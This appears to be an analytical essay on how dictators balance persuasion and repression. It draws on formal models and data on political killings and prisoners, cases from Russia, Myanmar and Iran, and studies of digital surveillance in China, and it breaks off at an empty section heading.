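Persuasion usually fails when the public starts out hostile. With a starting belief of 5%, even the best persuasion policy has only a 10% chance of winning support. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025) found in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* that persuasion also works less well on a varied audience, so rulers of diverse societies have to rely more on repression.

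Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with the same audience could work better than the best policy of this kind. But this result applies only to people who reason correctly. Those who forget to allow for bias could be easier to fool, while those who reject everything on state television would be harder to fool. Guriev and Treisman cite a Russian poll in which 21% thought television gave a full and objective picture, and another 46% thought they could get a lot of useful information from it. The 46% seem somewhat like the public in the example. The model's account of how people think would be wrong if they trusted media that praised every ruler as much as media that sometimes criticized one.

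### When threats make propaganda more effective

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader can't pay or threaten anyone. Gitmez and Sonin add punishment and argue that more repression leads to more propaganda, contrary to the view that propaganda replaces repression. If opposing the ruler becomes more dangerous, citizens will support a ruler they think less of. Suppose 30 of 100 rulers are competent, and the threat of punishment lowers how likely citizens must think it is that their ruler is competent before they support him from 50% to 40%. The ruler's highest possible chance of support then rises from 60% to 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, and the media can praise 45 of the 70 incompetent rulers instead of 30.

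Repression that removes the most skeptical citizens has a similar effect, because those who remain are easier to convince. Gitmez and Sonin point to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the government closed independent media and arrested or drove out thousands of opponents. Evidence that rulers tend to allow more honest media as they punish opponents more harshly would count against the theory.

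But some of the extra support comes from fear rather than consent. If threats lower the required belief all the way to 30%, everyone supports the ruler, even though the media praise everybody and their praise carries no information.

Gitmez and Sonin also find that when citizens choose their own sources, a ruler gains nothing by sending different messages to different people. This would make personalized propaganda less of an advance than it seems. But the finding would not apply to a ruler who knew each citizen's opinions and controlled what that citizen read.

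### What violence costs a ruler

Guriev and Treisman give more detail on the costs of violence that Xu mentions, such as backlash, economic damage and international sanctions, and add some others:

- It can provoke more protest. They cite 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which governments responded to unarmed protests with violence that killed more than 25 people. The crackdown set off further mobilization in 30% of cases and defections from the security forces in 17%.
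- Foreign investment falls, money leaves the country, and entrepreneurs emigrate.
- It ruins a reputation for competence. After troops shot the Philippine opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport in 1983, President Marcos couldn't credibly deny involvement, and the murder set off the movement that brought him down.
- The people who have to carry it out may refuse, especially if they are educated and have ties abroad.
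- It may make retirement dangerous. Among autocrats who had ruled for at least five years, Guriev and Treisman found that 36% of those with no recorded political killings suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. For those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year, the figure was 86%.

These risks are real but easy to exaggerate. In 70% of the cases, the crackdown did not set off further mobilization, and a ruler who otherwise expects to fall might accept those odds. Backlash was more common in richer countries and where the opposition had its own media, so violence is probably less risky for the ruler of a poor country with no free press. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that the retirement figures don't establish cause. Rulers with many enemies may both kill more people and meet worse ends.

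Violence also leaves the ruler badly informed. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler learns about what they think, which Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma." This reverses the persuasion example, because the ruler now receives the distorted signal. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. If fear makes people cheer an unpopular ruler 3/7 of the time, a ruler who sees a cheering crowd has only a 50% chance of being popular. If fear makes them cheer every time, the ruler learns nothing from the crowd.

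*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a ruler who hears public expressions of support, cannot be sure they are sincere, and must decide whether to mobilize the security forces. Mobilizing is expensive and may be unnecessary, but an unpopular ruler who has not mobilized will fall if the opposition acts. The opposition hears the same expressions of support and also has to guess whether they are sincere.

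Under mild repression, cheering is believable, so the opposition stays home and the ruler doesn't need troops. Under moderate repression, the ruler may bet that the cheering is sincere while the opposition bets that it isn't. Gehlbach and colleagues compare this to the case of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who looked shocked when a crowd assembled by his party jeered him in December 1989, and who was dead within four days. Under heavy repression, the ruler doesn't trust the cheering and mobilizes the security forces every time, which takes little extra effort because they are already in place. A ruler who has invested heavily in force therefore has good reason to keep using it.

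Partly free elections ease the dilemma, because a win can convince the opposition that the ruler is popular. Gehlbach and colleagues find that when elections are available, a ruler who faces few constraints on building a repressive apparatus wants less repression, but a ruler who would find it moderately hard to build one wants more. So Guriev and Treisman could be right about some countries, and Gitmez and Sonin about others.

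All of this depends on repression making it harder for rulers to know what people think. If the secret police could reliably find out, as Xu expects digital surveillance to help them do, the dilemma would mostly disappear.

### Police who stop protests before they start

Preventing a protest can spare a ruler many of the problems a massacre would create, but it requires a security agency, which has interests of its own. Svolik links the origins of military dictatorship to the use of soldiers for repression, because soldiers strong enough to protect a ruler from the public can also make demands of the ruler.

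Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model two ways in which security agents can exploit their position. In "politics," they take some of the benefits of power away from the ruler. In "corruption," they enrich themselves without reducing the ruler's share, for example by extorting shopkeepers. Dragu and Przeworski find that both sides do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the only option, even though it reduces the ruler's share. The chance to make money through corruption distorts the agents' incentives to prevent threats to the ruler.

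The model assumes that the ruler can't fully monitor the agents. Evidence that corrupt agencies protected their rulers as well as honest ones would refute the model's conclusion, but researchers would need a good measure of protection. Budgets and staff numbers are not good measures because, as Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) show in *Strength in Numbers?*, a government with a corrupt security service may spend more and still be less able to repress.

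Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, added technology to such models. Phones and social media make it easier both to organize protests and to find the organizers. In their model, the government decides how much effort to put into prevention while the opposition decides how much to put into organizing. The government falls only if prevention fails and the protest then succeeds.

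A simple version shows what can happen. Let *r* be the chance that prevention works and *p* the chance that a protest succeeds if it gets started. Each side's cost is its effort squared, divided by 2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. The government's best choice is *r* = *tp*, so it prevents more when it expects more opposition. The opposition's best choice is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*), so it tries less when it expects more prevention. Solving the two together gives these results:

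| Technology (*t*) | Prevention works (*r*) | Protest succeeds if it starts (*p*) | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

At first, better technology makes the government more likely to fall. Later it makes the government much safer, even though organizing gets easier for the opposition at every step. The turning point depends on the cost formula, but Dragu and Lupu prove that preventive repression rises under much more general conditions. It rises even when a new technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. The government would rather block that kind of technology and allow technology that mainly helps the police, such as facial recognition.

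The model's main assumptions are that preventive repression requires fewer and fewer resources as technology improves, and that a government's best response to a stronger opposition is more preventive repression. Nobody in the model can be persuaded or bought off. The model would be wrong if, other things being equal, better technology regularly went with less preventive repression or with more organized opposition.

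Dragu and Lupu warn that killings could fall when a government succeeds in preventing protests, because police would have no protests to put down by force. Guriev and Treisman also expect fewer killings, but because the ruler has become popular. A fall in killings therefore can't show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what people in dictatorships with few killings think of their rulers, and how often police detain people before a protest begins.

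## How dictators' methods have changed since 1945

Dictators who took office in the 2000s killed and jailed far fewer opponents than those who took office in the 1970s and 1980s. This finding comes from Guriev and Treisman's dataset of the methods postwar dictators used to keep control, and it is the best statistical evidence that rulers have moved away from force. But the data stop in 2015. Since then, Russia has jailed thousands of opponents, and Myanmar and Iran have shot protesters.

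### Counting the dead and the jailed

Guriev and Treisman used the Polity dataset, which scores each country from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), and treated any country below 6 as a nondemocracy. They looked for every leader who first came to power after 1945 and held it in a nondemocracy for at least five years in a row. They drew estimates of killings and prisoners from more than 950 sources, including newspapers, histories, human rights reports and truth commission findings.

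They counted a death as a political killing if agents of the state killed a nonviolent person for political reasons. This included assassinations, executions and police fire on unarmed crowds. They also counted every death of a political prisoner in custody, even if the authorities blamed illness, because the state is responsible for prisoners' medical care. They didn't count deaths in fighting between two armed sides. They defined a political prisoner as anyone the state held for more than a few hours for political reasons, unless that person had committed violence.

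Guriev and Treisman averaged killings over each leader's whole time in office. For prisoners, they used the worst year's count, because complete annual counts don't exist. They grouped leaders by the decade they took office.

| Share of dictators who | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
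| Held more than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| First took office through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The last group has only 32 leaders, so the 28% is nine people. For the share to be 62%, another eleven would have to have killed more than ten people a year without the sources recording it, which is hard to believe. Each comparison starts from the decade after which the measure began to fall. This makes the drop look as big as possible, but the drop is too big for the choice of decade alone to explain.

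Rarer civil wars since the 1990s do not explain the decline in killings under dictators, and neither does the fact that newer dictators had less time to commit atrocities late in their careers. When Guriev and Treisman excluded leaders who faced civil wars or ruled for more than ten years, the share with more than ten killings a year still fell from 61% in the 1970s group to 17% in the 2000s group. A separate dataset of massacres, each with at least 1,000 noncombatant deaths, also shows a decline. In 1992, 33% of nondemocracies had such a massacre under way, compared with 12% in 2013.

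There are big exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who took office in 2000 and averaged nearly 1,500 killings a year up to 2015. Fewer killings also don't necessarily mean more consent. In Cuba, killings fell from thousands a year under Fulgencio Batista to fewer than 100 under Fidel Castro and single digits under Raúl Castro, who still detained dissidents, but for a few days at a time instead of for years.

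### Violence in private, competence in public

Many earlier dictators wanted people to see their violence. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic had a dead rebel paraded through his home province in a chair and made peasants dance with the body. Francisco Franco of Spain had a sentence called *garrote y prensa*, strangulation with press coverage. Guriev and Treisman argue that a weak state needs such horror because it catches so few of the people who defy it.

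Newer rulers more often disguise repression, especially by charging opponents with ordinary crimes, which have included corruption, adultery, disrupting traffic and illegal elk hunting. When Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia arrested the opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim under a security law in 1998, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore scolded him for not using an ordinary criminal charge. The tactic is older than informational autocracy, though. Nicolae Ceaușescu told his security chief to arrest Romanian dissidents as embezzlers or speculators. The evidence on concealment is mostly anecdotal, so it shows that rulers hide violence but not how much more often they do so now.

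Guriev and Treisman gathered more systematic evidence from speeches. They counted words in broadcast addresses by 18 leaders, using separate lists of words about violence, the economy and public services.

| Share of words about | Seven overt dictators | Five informational autocrats | Six democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.41% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Economic performance | 0.99% | 2.28% | 1.87% |
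| Public services | 0.12% | 0.58% | 0.32% |

Lee's speeches dealt with the economy almost as much as International Monetary Fund briefings do. Stalin's public addresses used violent words about as often as a prosecutor's closing argument in a war crimes trial. The period alone can't explain the gap, because Franklin Roosevelt, one of the democrats in the comparison, also belonged to the more violent age of Stalin, Hitler and Mussolini. The choice of speeches matters more, because Guriev and Treisman left out wartime speeches, so the comparison describes only how these leaders talk in peacetime. The result may no longer hold for Vladimir Putin, one of the five informational autocrats.

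Less violent dictators also fared better after leaving office. Guriev and Treisman found that 46% of dictators who had held political prisoners suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving, compared with 17% of those who had held none. Among dictators accused of torture, the share was 49%, compared with 26% among those not accused. These comparisons include only rulers who left office. If violence helps some dictators stay for life, as Guriev and Treisman concede it might, the figures overstate its danger to the ruler.

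### Why violence fell, and whether it had to stay down

Guriev and Treisman attribute the fall in violence mainly to education. Educated people are harder to terrorize because they are better at organizing opposition, and terrorizing them does more economic damage because a modern economy depends on them. Education has risen sharply in many nondemocracies, and the increase correlates with the fall in violence.

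They think the human rights movement and global media also contributed, by making visible brutality more damaging to rulers. So did the end of the Cold War, which discredited Marxism. An ideology that paints opponents as evil helps persuade policemen to hurt them, and the share of nondemocracies with an official ideology fell from 42% in 1983 to around 20% in the 1990s and 2000s. The change came largely from new rulers replacing old ones, although a few rulers, like Lee, became less repressive while in office.

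These explanations predict different futures. If education is the main cause, violence should stay low, because populations rarely become less educated. If foreign pressure was the main cause, violence could return as soon as other governments stopped caring. A return to force since 2015 would be evidence that education alone doesn't keep violence low, though it could still be one cause.

Education also makes rule by persuasion harder in Guriev and Treisman's model, and they expected continued development to eventually leave democracy as the only stable outcome. Taiwan followed this path, moving from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then to democracy in the 1990s. But a ruler who can no longer fool an educated public could instead start jailing people, which Guriev and Treisman thought might already have happened in Turkey.

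### What the data leave out

The most recent group in the dataset is dictators who took office in the 2000s. This excludes Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, whose government took power in Egypt in 2013, and the general who seized power in Myanmar in 2021. The dataset would not show a rise in violence that began with rulers of the 2010s.

The possibility of undercounting deaths is a harder objection to answer, because Guriev and Treisman themselves argue that modern rulers hide their violence. They reply that the bias probably runs the other way. There are more human rights monitors than in 1960, and they have better access to news, so researchers should be missing fewer deaths now, and the true decline may be steeper than the measured one.

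That is convincing for killings, since a body is hard to hide and relatives ask questions. It is less convincing for prisoners, because if a court convicts a dissident of fraud, a researcher has to know the case to count it as political. Governments can also stop publishing data researchers rely on. Russia's court administration withheld part of its 2025 statistics on people convicted under laws used for political persecution, including a whole chapter on crimes against the constitutional order and state security, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия засекретила данные о политзаключенных и преступлениях силовиков* (2026).

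Averaging over a ruler's whole career can also hide an increase in killing. Suppose a ruler kills four opponents a year for 22 years and then 15 a year for the next five. The career average is about six a year, below the threshold of ten, even though the regime has become almost four times as deadly.

### Russia since 2022

Something close to that example has happened in Russia. Guriev and Treisman classed Putin as an informational autocrat partly because there had been fewer than five political killings a year under him and he had never held more than 100 political prisoners. In *Autocracies in the information age*, a 2020 interview published by the American Economic Association, Treisman said that Putin had become "slightly more violently repressive" but that the number of political prisoners was still quite low.

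The number of political prisoners in Russia is no longer low. Memorial, one of Russia's oldest human rights groups, listed 195 in one year before the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Number of Political Prisoners in Russia Jumps to 195*. Memorial's *Political Repression in Russia in 2025* shows the list growing from 803 to 1,265 in a single year. Memorial also keeps a wider list of people who have lost their liberty in cases that look political. This list grew from 2,662 to 4,884 during 2025, according to Memorial's *2025 Annual Report*, and had reached 5,567 by the end of June 2026, according to its *Barometer of Repression* (2026). Even by the stricter list, Putin has more than 1,000 political prisoners, a level that only 16% of the dictators of the 2000s had exceeded.

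Part of this growth comes from older cases. Of the people Memorial recognized as political prisoners in 2025, 80% had faced prosecution in earlier years. New prosecutions inside Russia have barely risen, from 1,339 in the first nine months of 2025 to 1,393 in the same months of 2026, according to The Insider's *FSB-linked charges appear in 67% of Russia's political cases in 2026* (2026; the FSB is Russia's domestic security service). Arrests at protests fell by two-thirds in 2025.

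But punishments have become harsher. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, reports in *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) that the average sentence rose from six years in 2021 to eight in 2025. Longer sentences increase the number of prisoners even if arrests stay flat. If courts jailed 1,000 people a year, the number in prison would level off at 6,000 with six-year sentences and 8,000 with eight-year ones. Acquittals won't slow this growth, at least in cases connected with the war. The Insider's *Russia is persecuting more than 4,000 people in politically motivated cases* (2026) reported that courts had reached 2,730 verdicts in those cases by February 2026 without acquitting anyone.

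Most of this is targeted repression. Prosecutions of Alexei Navalny's supporters rose from 69 to 143 in a year, and nearly all were for donating money to his anti-corruption foundation. Such prosecutions serve as a warning to everyone else who donated, even when the person charged made a small donation years ago and is no threat to the Kremlin.

Memorial has also documented at least 69 deaths since the invasion among people the authorities had persecuted for political reasons, according to Meduza's *Russian rights group documents at least 69 deaths among victims* (2026). Illness and lack of medical care killed 29 of them, beatings and torture killed at least 20, and another ten killed themselves. Memorial lists Navalny's death in a penal colony in 2024 as a deliberate killing. The 69 deaths average about 15 a year. Most would count as political killings under Guriev and Treisman's rules,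 though a few of the victims died under house arrest or soon after their release. Russia has therefore probably crossed the threshold of ten political killings a year, but remains far below the thousands a year under a dictator like Batista.

None of these figures includes people killed in the fighting in Ukraine, because the dataset leaves out two-sided violence. This exclusion makes sense for studying how rulers control their own populations, but it means a ruler can start the largest war in Europe since 1945 and still have a fairly mild score.

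Repression is much heavier where Russia rules people who never accepted its rule. The Insider, using figures from Memorial, reports 1.2 new political prosecutions per 100,000 residents a year inside Russia's recognized borders, 4.6 in Crimea and 9.1 in the other occupied regions of Ukraine. This fits the formal models, in which persuasion fails when the public starts out hostile.

It is tempting to treat the invasion as the trigger, but the change started earlier. *The Putin Myth*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, dates the tightening to Putin's return to the presidency in 2012, with a sharp acceleration in January 2021, when the government jailed Navalny. It shut down Memorial itself that December, two months before the invasion. (The group's members have carried on its work.)

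Guriev and Treisman have changed how they classify Putin. In their book *Spin Dictators*, published in April 2022, they call an informational autocrat a "spin dictator" and a ruler who relies on open repression a "fear dictator." They finished it before the invasion of Ukraine and presented Putin as a spin dictator, but warned that he was relying more and more on force. That same April, in FREE Policy Briefs' *Sergei Guriev* (2022), Guriev described Putin as turning into a fear dictator. Treisman agreed in Meduza's *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023), adding that some attempts at manipulation remained. He thought Putin had lost faith in the sophisticated techniques of his early years and turned from political advisers and liberal economists to the intelligence services, who know how to intimidate people.

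This is a fair reply, since Guriev and Treisman never claimed that informational autocracy was permanent. But it weakens the theory as a guide to the future. If a ruler counts as an informational autocrat until he starts filling the prisons, the label is little help in predicting what he will do next. Guriev did make one testable prediction. In a February 2023 interview with Project Syndicate, he argued that the regime's life expectancy had fallen abruptly. By late 2026, the regime had lasted more than three and a half years since the interview.

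More Russians also expressed support for Putin and optimism about the future after the invasion than before it, according to Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2024), who used surveys by Gallup and the Levada Center, a Russian pollster. Neither the mobilization of 2022 nor the Wagner mercenary group's rebellion in 2023 lowered support or optimism in the surveys for long. Fear must explain some of this. But Treisman also thinks that many people want to believe they live in a decent, democratic country and so cooperate with propaganda that tells them they do, which is why Putin still holds elections. The Russian government has added force to persuasion more than it has replaced persuasion with force.

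### Myanmar and Iran

Myanmar's generals turned to force after losing an election. They had allowed competitive voting for about a decade, under a constitution that reserved a quarter of parliamentary seats for the army. Aung San Suu Kyi's party won landslides in 2015 and November 2020. In February 2021 the army seized power, alleging fraud. When crowds protested, troops killed hundreds of unarmed people within a few months and jailed thousands, and the country slid into civil war.

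*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists the coup among the steepest one-year falls in democracy anywhere since 2000. The report comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which has thousands of experts rate political conditions in every country. The generals had tried to keep power through a partly free system, but they abandoned that system when voters kept choosing someone else.

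The civil war also shows how hard Guriev and Treisman's rules would be to apply today. If an air strike kills both villagers and fighters, only the villagers should count as unarmed civilians. Someone would have to tell the two apart, in places few journalists can reach.

Iran is different because its rulers never gave up open violence. They hold elections but decide who may run, and they have an official religious ideology of the kind that Guriev and Treisman associate with harsh repression. Security forces killed hundreds of people and arrested thousands during the mass protests that followed a rise in fuel prices in November 2019, when the government also shut down the internet across the country. They did so again during the protests that began in September 2022 after the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf.

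The collapse of the currency set off the protests at the end of December 2025, and in January 2026 the security forces killed thousands. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but even the low ones make this far bloodier than the earlier crackdowns. Xu's argument would lead us to expect indiscriminate repression on this scale only from a regime that feared for its survival.

Of the three cases, only Putin's Russia is clearly an informational autocracy that changed its methods. Putin relied on persuasion first and later added fear. Myanmar's generals canceled an election after losing it, and Iran's rulers met each wave of protest with gunfire, as they had before.

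### The newest global figures

Three countries could be exceptions, but worldwide ratings have also worsened. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies in 2025, up from 22 in 2019. A closed autocracy doesn't hold multiparty elections for its head of government, so 13 more countries now lack the democratic facade that Guriev and Treisman saw spreading. Torture of political opponents became substantially more common in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. This was the first time torture ranked among the 20 indicators that had worsened in the most countries. Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, names intensified repression by authoritarian regimes as one of the main causes of a 20-year decline in freedom. *Repression meets resistance*, from the BTI, a German index of political and economic change, also reports that repression under authoritarian rule has kept rising.

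This doesn't cancel the earlier decline. V-Dem's experts rate conditions on a scale rather than counting victims, and a country that has worsened since 2015 may still be much less violent than it was in 1975. And some of the 33 countries aren't dictatorships.

Rulers have also kept the tools of consent. Media censorship worsened in 44 countries over the same decade, more countries than for any other indicator. Multiparty elections survive in 57 of the world's 92 autocracies, including Russia, which V-Dem still classes as an electoral autocracy. The figures are consistent with many governments increasing censorship, harassment of civic groups, and torture all at once.

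### Digital repression and physical violence

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested whether rulers use less violence when they have digital tools to stop opposition quietly, and found that they use more. The paper's index of digital repression combines six V-Dem ratings for 2000 to 2017, which cover censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and replacing foreign platforms with state-controlled ones. North Korea scored highest, Myanmar and Iran were near the top years before the crackdowns described above, and Russia was in the middle.

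Digital repression seemed to reduce protest. In a typical year, 58% of dictatorships faced at least one protest, and a one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The effect matters to rulers because protest has become more dangerous to them. Protests brought down 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share brought down by coups dropped from about a third to 9%.

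Frantz and colleagues then compared changes in digital repression with changes in an index of torture and political killing. The two rose together, whereas violence should have fallen if digital tools were replacing it. The result held when they excluded years of civil war and years in which a regime collapsed, and they found no sign that violence came first and digital repression followed. Their explanation is that police use surveillance to work out whom to hurt. In Egypt, for example, the government planted software on dissidents' phones, and reports linked this to the arrests of at least 33 opposition figures.

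The finding is important, but V-Dem's measurements have a weakness because its experts rated both digital repression and violence. An expert who sees a government shut down the internet and beat protesters in the same month may well lower all of that country's scores, including those for conditions that haven't changed much. Comparing year-to-year changes doesn't remove this problem, because that month affects the change in both ratings.

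The Cambodian case study has a similar difficulty. Anti-government protests there fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 as the government blocked websites and set up a unit to monitor the internet. But the government had also used brute force on the protesters, so we can't tell how much the monitoring contributed.

It is also unclear whether any of this keeps rulers in power. Dictatorships with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of just under 4%. But when a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse didn't measurably change. The first result may just mean that strong regimes can afford more surveillance.

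The index leaves out propaganda, so the study compares one kind of coercion with another. It doesn't show whether rulers who get better at persuading people hurt fewer of them. But it is evidence against the idea that more modern dictatorships are automatically gentler, and against Dragu and Lupu's suggestion that killings could fall as prevention improves.

### Do rulers prefer consent?

The pioneers of informational autocracy gave practical rather than moral reasons for avoiding violence. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, had organized death squads before he turned to bribery. When an aide suggested threatening to kill a television owner, he answered, "Remember why Pinochet had his problems. We will not be so clumsy." Instead, the government revoked the owner's citizenship, and he lost control of his station under the rules on foreign ownership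 of media.

Lee Kuan Yew told China's premier, Li Peng, that the crackdown at Tiananmen had been a mistake because the world's television cameras were there. Lee had once broken up a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and warning the parents about dysentery. Li also treated the choice as one of technique, replying that China's leaders were completely inexperienced in such matters.

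So rulers seem to rely on consent while it is easier than force. Russia and Myanmar support this, since rulers in both countries turned to violence when they lost confidence in consent. But not all rulers do. Taiwan's ruling party let competitive elections develop, and Mexico's gave up the presidency when it lost in 2000. Lists of crackdowns omit rulers who lost support and left, so they can't show how often losing support leads to violence.

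It is harder to explain why the two groups differ, because the dataset records the methods each ruler used but not those available. A dictator who never fired on a crowd may have been confident of winning without doing so, or may have doubted that the soldiers would obey. To find out whether any ruler prefers consent, we would need one who could use force without any downside and still chose not to, and human rulers almost never have that option.

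A dictator's preference for manipulation over violence is also less useful for predicting harm than it seems. By Guriev and Treisman's measures, Putin was among the milder dictators for most of his time in office, and a count of killings in 2015 would not have helped anyone predict the war he started in 2022. He used those milder years to take control of television, the courts and the regional governments, and by 2022 nobody in Russia was in a position to stop him.

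## What digital surveillance does to arrests, welfare spending and protest

Frantz and colleagues compared whole countries, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of surveillance. This is easier when comparing places within one country, because they share a ruler and roughly the same laws. Researchers often use difference-in-differences for this. They measure how much an outcome changed in places that got a surveillance system, then subtract the change in places that didn't. The remainder is the system's estimated effect, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If security spending grew by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points.

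### Arrests and welfare in Chinese counties

Xu used this method to test whether rulers who can identify their radical opponents arrest more people and spend less on public goods. Paying radicals instead of arresting them rarely works, because they demand a lot of money, can take it and protest anyway, and know the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed. People who aren't paid may also resent those who are.

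The test was China's Golden Shield Project, which the police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports, and added tools for searching online posts. Local police kept a blacklist that included petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. If a petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police, who stopped the journey. The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties began using between 2008 and 2012.

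Xu's data cover about 2,860 counties, which average around 500,000 residents. County governments pay for both local policing and much of the welfare system, and their leaders' careers depend on keeping the peace, so they face a dictator's budget problem on a smaller scale.

| Surveillance | Outcome | Difference from counties without it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and ID tracking, complete by 2005 | Security spending | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
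| | Welfare spending | Grew by about 31 million yuan less |
| | Farm spending | Grew by about 10 million yuan less |
| | Education spending | No clear difference |
| Street cameras, 2008 to 2012 | Political detentions | About 0.1 more per county a year |
| | Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| | Grain output | 4.7% lower |
| | Welfare centers, school enrollment | No clear difference |

The 11.6% figure is the difference-in-differences estimate, and the 3.6% figure comes from a method that adjusts for each county's spending the year before. If either method describes the data correctly, the true effect should lie between the two.

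The average county had 0.13 recorded political detentions a year, so an extra 0.1 is a rise of about three-quarters. The absolute increase is tiny, at one more detention per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties. Of the recorded cases, 82% involved political offenses such as forming associations or spreading information, which help people organize protests.

Local governments with better information put less of their growing budgets into the benefits that buy support and more into the police, which counts against the view that better technology makes rulers rely more on consent. But these results don't support a prediction of mass violence either. Xu expects surveillance to make violent crackdowns less necessary, because police can act before a crowd forms, but didn't test this. The spending figures also leave out the army and the paramilitary police, who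 would do most of the shooting. There is direct evidence that surveillance favors targeted repression over co-optation, but the claim that it also favors targeted repression over mass violence rests mostly on argument.

The welfare result is the less secure half of the study. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first systems were complete, and the estimates in yuan give a lot of weight to counties with big budgets. Xu considers whether counties cut welfare simply because they had spent the money on police, and replies that the shortfall in welfare, farm and education spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. That figure includes a drop in education spending that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without it, the shortfall is about 40% larger than the increase, which still supports Xu's reply but less strongly.

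The farm results for the camera counties are odd. Xu argues that city cameras can't have made rural welfare more efficient, so efficiency doesn't explain the lower harvests. But it's also hard to see how city cameras would lead officials to neglect farmers. Perhaps the pilot counties were urbanizing faster than the others and losing farmland, although Xu controlled for population and for the size of local industry and agriculture.

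A different problem with the detention figures is that they include only cases that human rights groups heard about. If those groups found it easier to track activists in pilot counties over the same years, recorded detentions would have risen even if arrests had not. Excluding Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, leaves the higher estimate at about 0.1 but halves the lower one, from 0.08 to 0.04. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed, perhaps because police had run out of dissidents to arrest or because dissidents had learned to hide.

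Datasets of detentions or killings also miss other kinds of punishment. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them through the bureaucracy in a searchable program. According to research Xu cites, people on the list later lost about 5% of their earnings. In China, the government barred the investigative reporter Liu Hu from planes and high-speed trains. A government can easily impose penalties like these once it has a person's name and ID number.

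### What happens to protest

Sixty extra detentions a year could still matter if they frightened many other people. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes a later experiment in which Xu gave more than 500 students at two Chinese universities one of three accounts of how the authorities were handling a campus issue: with digital surveillance, with human informers, or with no surveillance. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join in.

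The informers did much more damage than digital surveillance to the students' trust in one another and their belief that the regime was legitimate. Digital surveillance slightly reduced trust and had no clear effect on legitimacy. Xu's explanation is that people react to signs of another person watching them, and digital surveillance doesn't produce those signs. If this is right, digital surveillance weakens the conflict between repression and legitimation that Gerschewski described, because a ruler can deter people without losing as much of their support. Some polls find that most Chinese people approve of the government's social credit system. However, the experiment measured what students said after reading a scenario, and students who feel watched may be careful about what they tell a researcher.

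In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese government purchasing records with 9,267 incidents of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as threats of a boycott. In the three months after a rise in unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest more than anticipating it.

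It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because the places that buy the most tend to have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police don't control but which affects how many people turn out and how easily police can deploy. They predicted unrest in each area from thunder, rain and other weather conditions, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition.

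Such weather led to fewer extra incidents where police had bought more facial recognition. If a spell of it normally leads to four, it would lead to three in an area whose police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and to two or fewer with a similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference, presumably because nobody can watch thousands of screens. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects well-run local governments that like new technology.

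The main estimate is borderline statistically significant, and software purchases aren't random, as the weather is. A local government that buys facial recognition after a protest may also delete more posts, detain more organizers or settle more complaints. Beraja and colleagues allowed for police hiring, past unrest and local officials' career incentives, but their data don't show what the police did with the software. They also say that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability. A fall in unrest also doesn't show that people had become happier with the government. In Xu's experiment, students who expected no one else to protest planned to stay at home, whatever they thought of the government.

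### The people behind the cameras

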